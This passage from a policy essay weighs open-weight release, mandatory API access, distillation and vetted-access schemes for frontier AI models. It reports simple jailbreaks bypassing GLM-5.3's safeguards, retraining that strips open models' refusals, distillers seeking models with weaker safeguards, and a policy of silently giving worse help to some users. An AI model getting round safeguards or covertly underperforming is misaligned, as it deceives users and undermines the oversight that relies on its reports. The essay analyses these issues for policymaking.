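Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American assessment. GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

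Training open models to refuse harmful requests more reliably would help only a little. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that with enough effort anyone can undo the safeguards of any open model, so protective training can at most make this slow and expensive. Once one person has done it, others can copy the altered model as easily as the original.

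Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assessed the worst case by testing how much the model could help with dangerous biology after deliberate tampering. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on this test. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, though other open models had done about as well on the same test.

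This kind of test helps a developer decide whether to publish a model but does not make the model safer. OpenAI chose to publish gpt-oss-120b and could have held it back after a bad result. A developer under a legal duty to publish would have to release its model even after a bad result, unless the law made an exception.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can try to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is harder to reverse than refusal training because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

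The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but also one in which it failed on gpt-oss. The effects of filtering seem to last best when it removes a whole scientific field. It does less for narrow topics or for general behaviors such as complying with harmful requests. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

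Hacking is harder to filter because the same knowledge helps people write and repair software. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not exceed what freely available models could already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of attacks on real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

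With the cuts, the model solved about a tenth fewer tasks than it otherwise would have, but still more than twice as many as its predecessor. The uncut version would have set a new high for open models, but the published one did not beat the 85.7% that Moonshot reports for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The cuts were a real but small restraint. One likely reason is that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, so the cuts could affect only the later stage. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it.

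A court that orders a developer to publish a finished model can't have the training data filtered afterwards. The developer would have to know before training that it must produce a version for release, and might have to train two models instead of one. For biology, a second model could be worth the expense, since most rivals have no use for detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. For hacking, a filter strong enough to protect the public would probably also make the model worse at programming, which many rivals want it for.

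### Releasing the weights after a delay

A law could let the leader keep each model closed for a fixed period and then require it to publish the weights. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives a reason to prefer delay to permanent secrecy. A government trying to limit who can build the most advanced systems can watch a few enormous data centres, but permanently keeping a particular ability from terrorists requires watching more and more people, because matching an old model keeps getting cheaper.

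Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with a few large stockpiles, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is clearly foreseen and when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, get the latest AI into defensive software, tighten the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts and delayed open release both lengthen the buffer. Toner supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while.

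Mandatory release on launch day would eliminate most of this buffer. Requiring release after a delay would preserve some of it. The requirement would make the capability available for misuse earlier by the natural lag minus the legal delay, or no earlier if the delay is longer than the lag.

| Legal delay | Natural lag of 4 months | Natural lag of 7 months | Natural lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
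| None | 4 months earlier | 7 months earlier | 24 months earlier |
| 3 months | 1 month earlier | 4 months earlier | 21 months earlier |
| 6 months | No change | 1 month earlier | 18 months earlier |
| 12 months | No change | No change | 12 months earlier |

With the lags of late 2026, requiring release after one year would add almost no misuse risk and give rivals almost nothing new, because comparable open models would already exist. The requirement would mainly protect rivals in case other developers stopped publishing. If that happened and the natural lag grew to two years, rivals would still get a one-year-old model, but attackers would also get it a year earlier than they otherwise would. If the model gave amateurs significant help with biological weapons, that extra year would cause about 30,000 deaths on average, at the lower of the two rates based on Greenblatt's estimate.

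The right delay before release also differs between dangers, since defences against disease take much longer to prepare than software fixes. A single delay for the whole model would have to cover the slowest defence, and by then the model would be of little use to a rival at the frontier. Filtering out hazardous biological knowledge would allow the rest to be released sooner.

A delay helps only if people use it to prepare defences. Toner thought that society had already entered the buffer for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens, and gave the American rules on DNA screening as an example of a defence to strengthen. But screening still had serious gaps in September 2026. A legislature could require publication only once the defences are ready, instead of on a fixed date. The leading developer would then benefit from slow preparation, and could argue each year that the country needed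 more time.

Toner admits that AI might advance too fast for society to adapt, or that several new threats might arrive together. New training techniques might also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. For example, Moonshot reports that its further training raised Kimi K3's score on the company's hacking test from 33.3% to at least 81% about three months after the original weights came out. Another well-equipped group could have started from the same public weights. The buffer for a capability can therefore end even if no one releases a model trained from scratch.

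Toner's argument also covers only misuse. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, so a delay chosen to give hospitals time to update their software would not be enough for a model that could copy itself.

### Releasing a smaller model

The leader could publish a smaller model trained for release instead of an old flagship. New businesses could build on it and researchers could study it, while the leader's most capable models stayed closed.

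But smaller models aren't always safer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk. A model that runs on a gaming computer doesn't have that barrier, and it doesn't need a hosting company that might notice a crime. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. In the formula for added harm, a smaller model lowers *u*, the help that each attacker gets, but may raise *N*, the number of people who can use it without supervision.

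It would also do little for the rivals that matter most, the companies trying to build the next frontier model, because they would start well behind the leader. As with Bell's patents, the benefit would go mainly to businesses that don't compete with the incumbent, such as a company making a customer-service product, which might need nothing better than the released model.

### Releasing to named rivals only

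A regulator could instead order the leader to give its current weights to a few approved competitors. These competitors could modify the model, build on it and set their own prices, much as they could if the weights were public. They would also have to maintain their own safeguards, so a criminal would still have to get past their filters and monitoring. Of all forms of weight release, this one helps frontier rivals the most for the least direct spread.

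The main danger is theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose the leader has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and four recipients with weaker security each have a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 36%. Most of that risk comes from the recipients, so inspecting them matters more than inspecting the leader.

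Theft of the weights could do less harm than publication. A state that stole them might keep them secret, which would limit how many people could use them but also leave everyone else unaware that they needed to prepare. A thief who posted them online would turn the limited release into a public one, and no court could reverse it.

The regulator could require each recipient to meet a strict security standard before receiving the weights. Clymer and colleagues expect protection against the best-equipped attackers to take years of work even at the leading companies, so the standard would exclude most start-ups. The recipients would probably be the second, third and fourth largest developers. This would stop one company from gaining a large lead, but it could leave the market to a small group of companies that all depend on government approval.

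Enforcement would also be difficult. A regulator could order a recipient that broke the rules to delete its copy, but could not easily verify that the recipient had done so. Once the recipient had used the weights to train a successor model, deleting the original would achieve very little.

### Whether restriction drives users out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that keeping models closed can make the world less safe. Most countries lack the computing power to train a frontier model. If they can't download one either, they have to rely on foreign cloud companies, get access through informal channels, or turn to providers outside Western rules. Activity that could have been audited then moves out of auditors' reach.

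Gomes notes that after the United States restricted exports of AI chips, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

The smuggling shows that determined buyers get around hardware controls. The survey is weaker support because it covered public AI tools in general, many of which are hosted services that their providers can still monitor even if the employer can't. The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 fit the argument better, because one group took its biology request to a less guarded model after Claude refused.

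Even so, the argument is stronger against banning open models than for forcing the leader to publish. People who download the leader's weights are as unsupervised as people who download someone else's, and they have a stronger model. Gomes accepts that the weights that give poorer countries independence also let people remove the safeguards, and proposes building checks into the chips that run the models. Older chips would lack these checks, which Gomes treats as one of the practical problems still to solve.

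Gomes objects to restriction "without governed alternatives", but a governed alternative need not involve publishing model weights. Gomes expects that if governments combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more users will stay where they can be audited, except those deliberately avoiding oversight. Honest users leave a closed model mainly because it is too expensive, unavailable in their country or likely to disappear without notice. Requiring providers to offer reliable hosted access on fair terms could address those complaints while leaving providers able to monitor and ban users.

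## Mandatory access through an API

A duty to provide API access would require a leading developer to sell the use of its models to every customer, including rivals, on fair and equal terms. The developer would keep the weights on its own machines. Leading developers already sell such access, but they decide whom to serve, and the duty would take away much of that discretion. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its consumer terms forbid customers from building competing products.

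Equal terms would have to cover more than price. A rival is also at a disadvantage if it gets a new model three months after the leader's own app does, or gets a slower version. Even an equal price can shut rivals out. Suppose an answer costs the leader 2 cents to produce, and the leader charges every outside customer 10 cents but sells its own assistant for 8 cents an answer. The leader earns 6 cents on each answer from its assistant, but a rival that buys access loses at least 2 cents on each answer if it matches that price. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To prevent it, a regulator would have to cap the access charge or keep comparing it with the leader's retail prices.

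### What the provider can see and stop

The provider's control begins with the account, for which a customer supplies a name, a means of payment and a rough location. The provider can also ask for proof of identity. Each request then passes through classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of weapons work, hacking or distillation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests went to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. If the classifiers flag nothing, the main model may still refuse the request because of its training. The provider can also change what it sends back. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training another model.

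Afterwards, the provider can search its records for patterns, which helps because misuse often looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using OpenAI's models.

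An API provider can't see what a customer does with an answer, or who is behind a customer that resells access. If a rival builds an assistant on Claude and a million people use it, Anthropic sees a single account with heavy traffic. A duty to serve rivals would create more such customers. The law could make each rival check its own users and follow up warnings from the provider, but the rival would then have to tell the provider, its competitor, a good deal about its customers.

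### What a rival can do with hosted access

API access clearly passes only one of the five tests of contestability. It lets a rival build a competing product, provided the law overrides any terms that forbid it. A company making accounting software, for example, would benefit because it could offer the best available model on the day that model is released, without training one itself. But its costs and supply would still depend on the leader.

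A rival can modify the model only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider offers one. The rival uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. The rival can use that version over the network but never gets its weights, and it loses the version when the provider retires the underlying model. It also has to give its examples, which may be the most valuable data it owns, to a competitor.

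Quality is harder to guarantee than price. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) recounts that Anthropic briefly had a policy of silently giving worse help with building frontier language models, which it disclosed in Fable 5's system card (its safety report on the model). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. When it made the limits visible, it promised that flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal (statement quoted in Willison, 2026).

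A share of only 0.03% would still include exactly the customers that a duty to serve is supposed to help. A regulator testing quality with ordinary requests would need more than 3,000 to expect the limits to affect one of them. It would do better to send the same frontier-development tasks through a rival's account and through the leader's own tools, and compare the results.

### Terms that bar competing models

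Fable 5's hidden limits enforced a rule already in Anthropic's contracts. In June 2026 its consumer terms barred people from using Claude "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including using it to "train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls this absurdly broad, because Anthropic could use it against almost any AI research. Read literally, it would also forbid a rival office assistant that ran on Claude, even if its developer trained no models.

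OpenAI and Google also restrict such use. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that all three companies regarded distillation by Chinese competitors as a breach of their terms of service. Researchers, including academics, often distil these companies' models too, and people largely accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

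Such terms mostly restrain companies that respect them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Companies that ignored such terms would have gained an advantage over ByteDance.

A legislature would have to decide separately whether to strike out the ban on competing products and the ban on training. Striking out the first would let rivals sell services that run on the leader's model. If the legislature also struck out the ban on training, rivals could use the model's answers to train their own models, and API access would become a way to transfer capability.

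### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends a large number of tasks to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use those grades to train the student further. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google's cheaper Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled from larger Gemini models.

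Distillation speeds up or replaces some stages of development, mainly the creation of training data, but Toner stresses that it can't copy a model wholesale. The developer of the student model still needs a capable model to start from, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Permission to distil would therefore help the companies just behind the leader much more than it would help a start-up. Those companies would partly pass the test of training a successor, since they would be learning only from models that the leader had put on sale.

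### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

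The US government then made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

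Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers than its February one. Because the periods differ, the table adds a daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
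| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The report also accused SenseTime and MiniMax, without giving counts. It alleged that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. If Moonshot had told its customers and held a licence, this would have been ordinary resale, which a duty to serve is meant to allow.

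China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called the April accusation "pure slander". In June, the state-run Global Times responded to an earlier accusation against Alibaba, which hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to kick away the ladder.

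The companies making these accusations compete with the accused, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. The counts also don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Toner sees strong evidence that distillation took place and expects it helped, but doubts it is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) agrees, noting that Z.ai credits that model's gains to further training on more practice tasks. A developer can't distil the software that runs such training at scale. But according to Anthropic, Z.ai also used Claude to write practice tasks and score training data, so some of the gains from further training may have depended on Claude.

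### Whether hacking skill spreads more slowly

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* tentatively explains that model's weakness by suggesting that filtered answers may pass on little hacking skill. If distillation generally works this way, a law permitting it would give rivals most of the useful abilities and few of the dangerous ones.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by more in hacking than in general ability. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 performed at or near the frontier's level on many coding tests, but completed 130 attack-development tasks in a timed test, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247.

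Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is a counterexample. It was better at hacking than its general ability would suggest. When it came out in June 2026, CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. On CAISI's own software-engineering test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) had made a similar point about the hacking skill of the earlier GLM 5.1.

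These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the developers also chose different training tasks. A better experiment would be to train identical students on filtered and unfiltered answers and test both at hacking. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. It gives no scores and has a commercial reason to portray distillation as dangerous, but the finding is plausible, because a model that gets better at reasoning about code will probably get better at finding flaws in it.

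Filters also protect only the model they are attached to. Anthropic reports that, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to obtain hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Z.ai then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. A duty to allow distillation would therefore need the same filtering standard for every provider it covered.

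Permitted distillation would probably still add less misuse risk than publishing the leader's weights. The student's developer gets filtered answers and needs time and money to train a model on them. But the student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, and its developer may publish the weights. A law could permit distillation only by named developers that agree to maintain safeguards and keep the resulting weights closed. These conditions would suit rivals such as Google or OpenAI better than Moonshot or Z.ai, whose businesses rely on open release.

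The conditions would be hard to enforce because saved answers are easy to resell. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks. Every rival that gained access under a duty to serve would accumulate more conversations it could sell.

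### Where a duty to serve conflicts with safety

A provider under such a duty would still need to ban accounts, sometimes very quickly. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, criminals using Claude went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A rule requiring a hearing before every ban would have let them finish before Anthropic could ban them.

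Bans can also affect innocent customers. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Other attackers used access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so cancelling a key would also have cut off its owner. Stricter filtering can also block harmless requests. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a rival that sends 10 million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 of them blocked, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests.

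Identity checks are compatible with equal treatment if every customer faces the same ones. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail. A duty to serve foreign customers would conflict with this policy. Providers also can't always tell which customers are foreign, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, whether or not the customer intends it. The provider can inspect the customer's training examples, test the fine-tuned model before switching it on, and keep its separate classifiers running. But a security company's training data may look much like a criminal's. If the law gave every customer a right to fine-tune, the provider would have to accept such data or prove that it was dangerous. It would be safer to guarantee fine-tuning for ordinary subjects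 and leave biology and hacking to a scheme for vetted users.

Withdrawing a whole model affects everyone who has built on it. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Access returned about two and a half weeks later. Older models such as Opus 4.8 kept working, so companies that could switch kept their services running at lower quality. A duty to serve could require providers to keep an older model available as a fallback and to give months of notice before retiring a model for commercial reasons. For safety withdrawals, the leader should also have to withdraw the model from its own products, so that inventing a danger to hurt a rival would hurt its own business too.

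### Who should decide a disputed refusal

The leader shouldn't make the final decision on whether to refuse a competitor, since it profits from the refusal. An ordinary court could take months, by which time a small company might have lost its customers. A competition authority could act faster but may not know whether a request about viruses is dangerous. The best judge would be a specialised regulator that could see the provider's records in confidence and call on government testers such as CAISI. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute. A company's decision to block access should be subject to the same kind of process.

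The provider could suspend service immediately, give the customer a reason within a day, and send its evidence to the regulator. For a business whose identity was already confirmed, the regulator could make a provisional ruling within three working days and a full one within a month, with an appeal to the courts afterwards. A provider that had refused service without good grounds would compensate the customer for lost business.

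Whether a suspension stays in force during a dispute should depend on the alleged danger. If the dispute concerns weapons or hacking, the suspension should stand until the ruling, because an attack can't be undone. If it concerns distillation, the harm is mostly commercial, and the regulator could let service continue under a daily limit. Without a limit, even a short dispute could allow extensive distillation. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, ten days would yield almost twice as many exchanges as the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February combined.

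Three days is too long for someone under attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Providers would need an emergency desk that could lift a block within minutes for a known company.

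Mistakes may also spread between providers. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about suspected Chinese distillation. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) warns that antitrust law may limit this cooperation and asks Congress to protect it. Sharing warnings makes it harder for a banned distiller to move to another provider, but it could also lead all three companies to refuse a customer whom one of them has falsely accused. If the regulator clears a customer, its ruling should therefore bind every provider that relied on the same warning.

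## Structured access for vetted users and rivals

With ordinary API access, every customer gets much the same model, so the provider has to set safeguards strict enough for the most dangerous customers, which also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills used to find and fix a flaw also help to exploit it. Structured access lets the provider give vetted users more of a model's capabilities than the public gets.

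Structured access often means fewer refusals for vetted users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for working attack code for an already published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer alternatives. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the code but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, wrote the code and tried it on a live server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so it was not much more skilled than the standard model. Structured access can also let outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings, which ordinary customers never see.

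### How a tiered scheme works

Designing such a scheme starts with sorting capabilities by how dangerous they are. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers and assign each AI system to one based on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The worst result decides the tier, so a developer couldn't get looser rules for a strong hacking model by selling it as a teaching aid.

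This method sorts whole systems, so a leading general-purpose model will nearly always land in the strictest tier because of a few capabilities. Companies instead vary the safeguards on a single model. Anthropic's programme relaxes only the hacking safeguards and keeps the biology safeguards on for everyone. This is better for competition because a rival that wants the model for accounting software doesn't have to pass a check meant for people who test the security of power grids.

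Next, the provider checks each applicant's identity and purpose. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, individuals must have a photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Purpose is harder to check than identity. A firm that attacks its clients' systems to test them can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

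The provider then matches applicants to capabilities. Anthropic has used three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
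| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

After admitting someone, the provider logs and reviews what they do. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep records. It closed the programme to most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock didn't yet support human review of automated warnings. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI warns that reapplying to its programme doesn't guarantee restored access.

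The limits on user numbers matter because a criminal can avoid vetting by taking over a vetted user's account. Suppose each approved user has an independent 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. An organisation with 25 users then has about a 22% chance of at least one takeover, and one with 75 users has about a 53% chance. OpenAI tries to lower the risk per user by requiring individual members to log in with a physical security key.

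### The programmes of 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026. It named 11 launch partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them working in fields such as power, water and health care. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

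Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if an attack on it succeeded. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing them makes sense for public safety, because one repair at such an organisation protects many others. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so its 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of them.

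The partners' head start was also short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached similar skill in about three. A defender who waited several weeks for approval therefore lost a good part of the benefit. On 30 November Anthropic widened access, extending the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted American public-sector teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

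OpenAI admitted far more people, and in April it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still met high refusal rates on the leading models. In August OpenAI created two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders its general models with looser safeguards, and Red gives them models trained specifically for security research and test attacks. OpenAI assesses applicants on their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

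The strongest specialised models still reach very few people at first. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI was giving GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of approved customers, with the rest of the Red tier to follow over the coming weeks. Researchers had used it to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the hacking safeguards.

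The US government helped choose the first users of GPT-5.6. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reported that twenty partners would get access. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that they could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

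Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government who was taking part. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that OpenAI needed permission and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

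### Who was left out

On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, Anthropic announced that the US government would let it restore Mythos 5 to some users, two weeks after an export directive had forced the model offline. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that the permission covered only "trusted" American organisations. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, including many in the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). The decision gave no access to organisations elsewhere, such as European banks, however good their security was.

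TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the government's criteria for access were unclear, so small firms had little chance to prepare an application. Anthropic publishes its criteria, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access without an accreditation. It needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. A firm founded six months ago can't meet those conditions, however skilled its hackers are. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, but they can get Defense Access.

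Each condition is an easy way to detect impostors, and together they favour companies that already have customers and paperwork. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that businesses outside security and biomedicine cannot get access to Mythos 5.2. They lose little, because they can use the same underlying model, with its safeguards, as the public Fable 5.2.

### Forethought's rules for sharing

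The company programmes concentrate on hacking, with separate routes for some biomedical users. Forethought considers a wider set of abilities that could help a small group seize power, and recommends a different rule for each:

| Ability | Who should have it | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Nobody outside a small circle, with several government bodies overseeing it | The ability is dangerous in itself, but a single holder could use it for a coup |
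| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, especially at AI developers and in the military, and others later | Several parties should check that defenders repair the flaws they find instead of secretly exploiting them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | Nobody should be able to build an AI with secret loyalties that others can't detect |
| Strategy and planning | The public, in most cases | If public release would be too dangerous, several independent groups should still have access |

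For strategic abilities that are too dangerous to publish, those groups are the developer's employees and board members, auditors, representatives of all political parties, and foreign governments. For dangerous abilities in general, Forethought names auditors, AI safety institutes, and representatives of the executive and the legislature as trusted recipients.

Forethought has a longer list of who should receive sensitive information, such as what a model can do, who uses it and how much computing power those users have. The essential recipients are a significant number of the developer's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as safety institutes and independent auditors. Where possible, Forethought would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists.

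Competing AI developers aren't on either list. This matters most for AI research, the ability a rival needs to keep up with the leader. Forethought still wants more than one frontier developer, partly because AI systems from different companies could monitor one another. If a government created a single national AI project anyway, Forethought would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Customers could then choose between sellers, but nobody would be competing to build a better model.

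### Access for watchdogs and access for competitors

Oversight access lets outsiders check a model or the people who control it, while competitive access lets them build a business on the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of oversight access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's full internal workings and fine-tune it.

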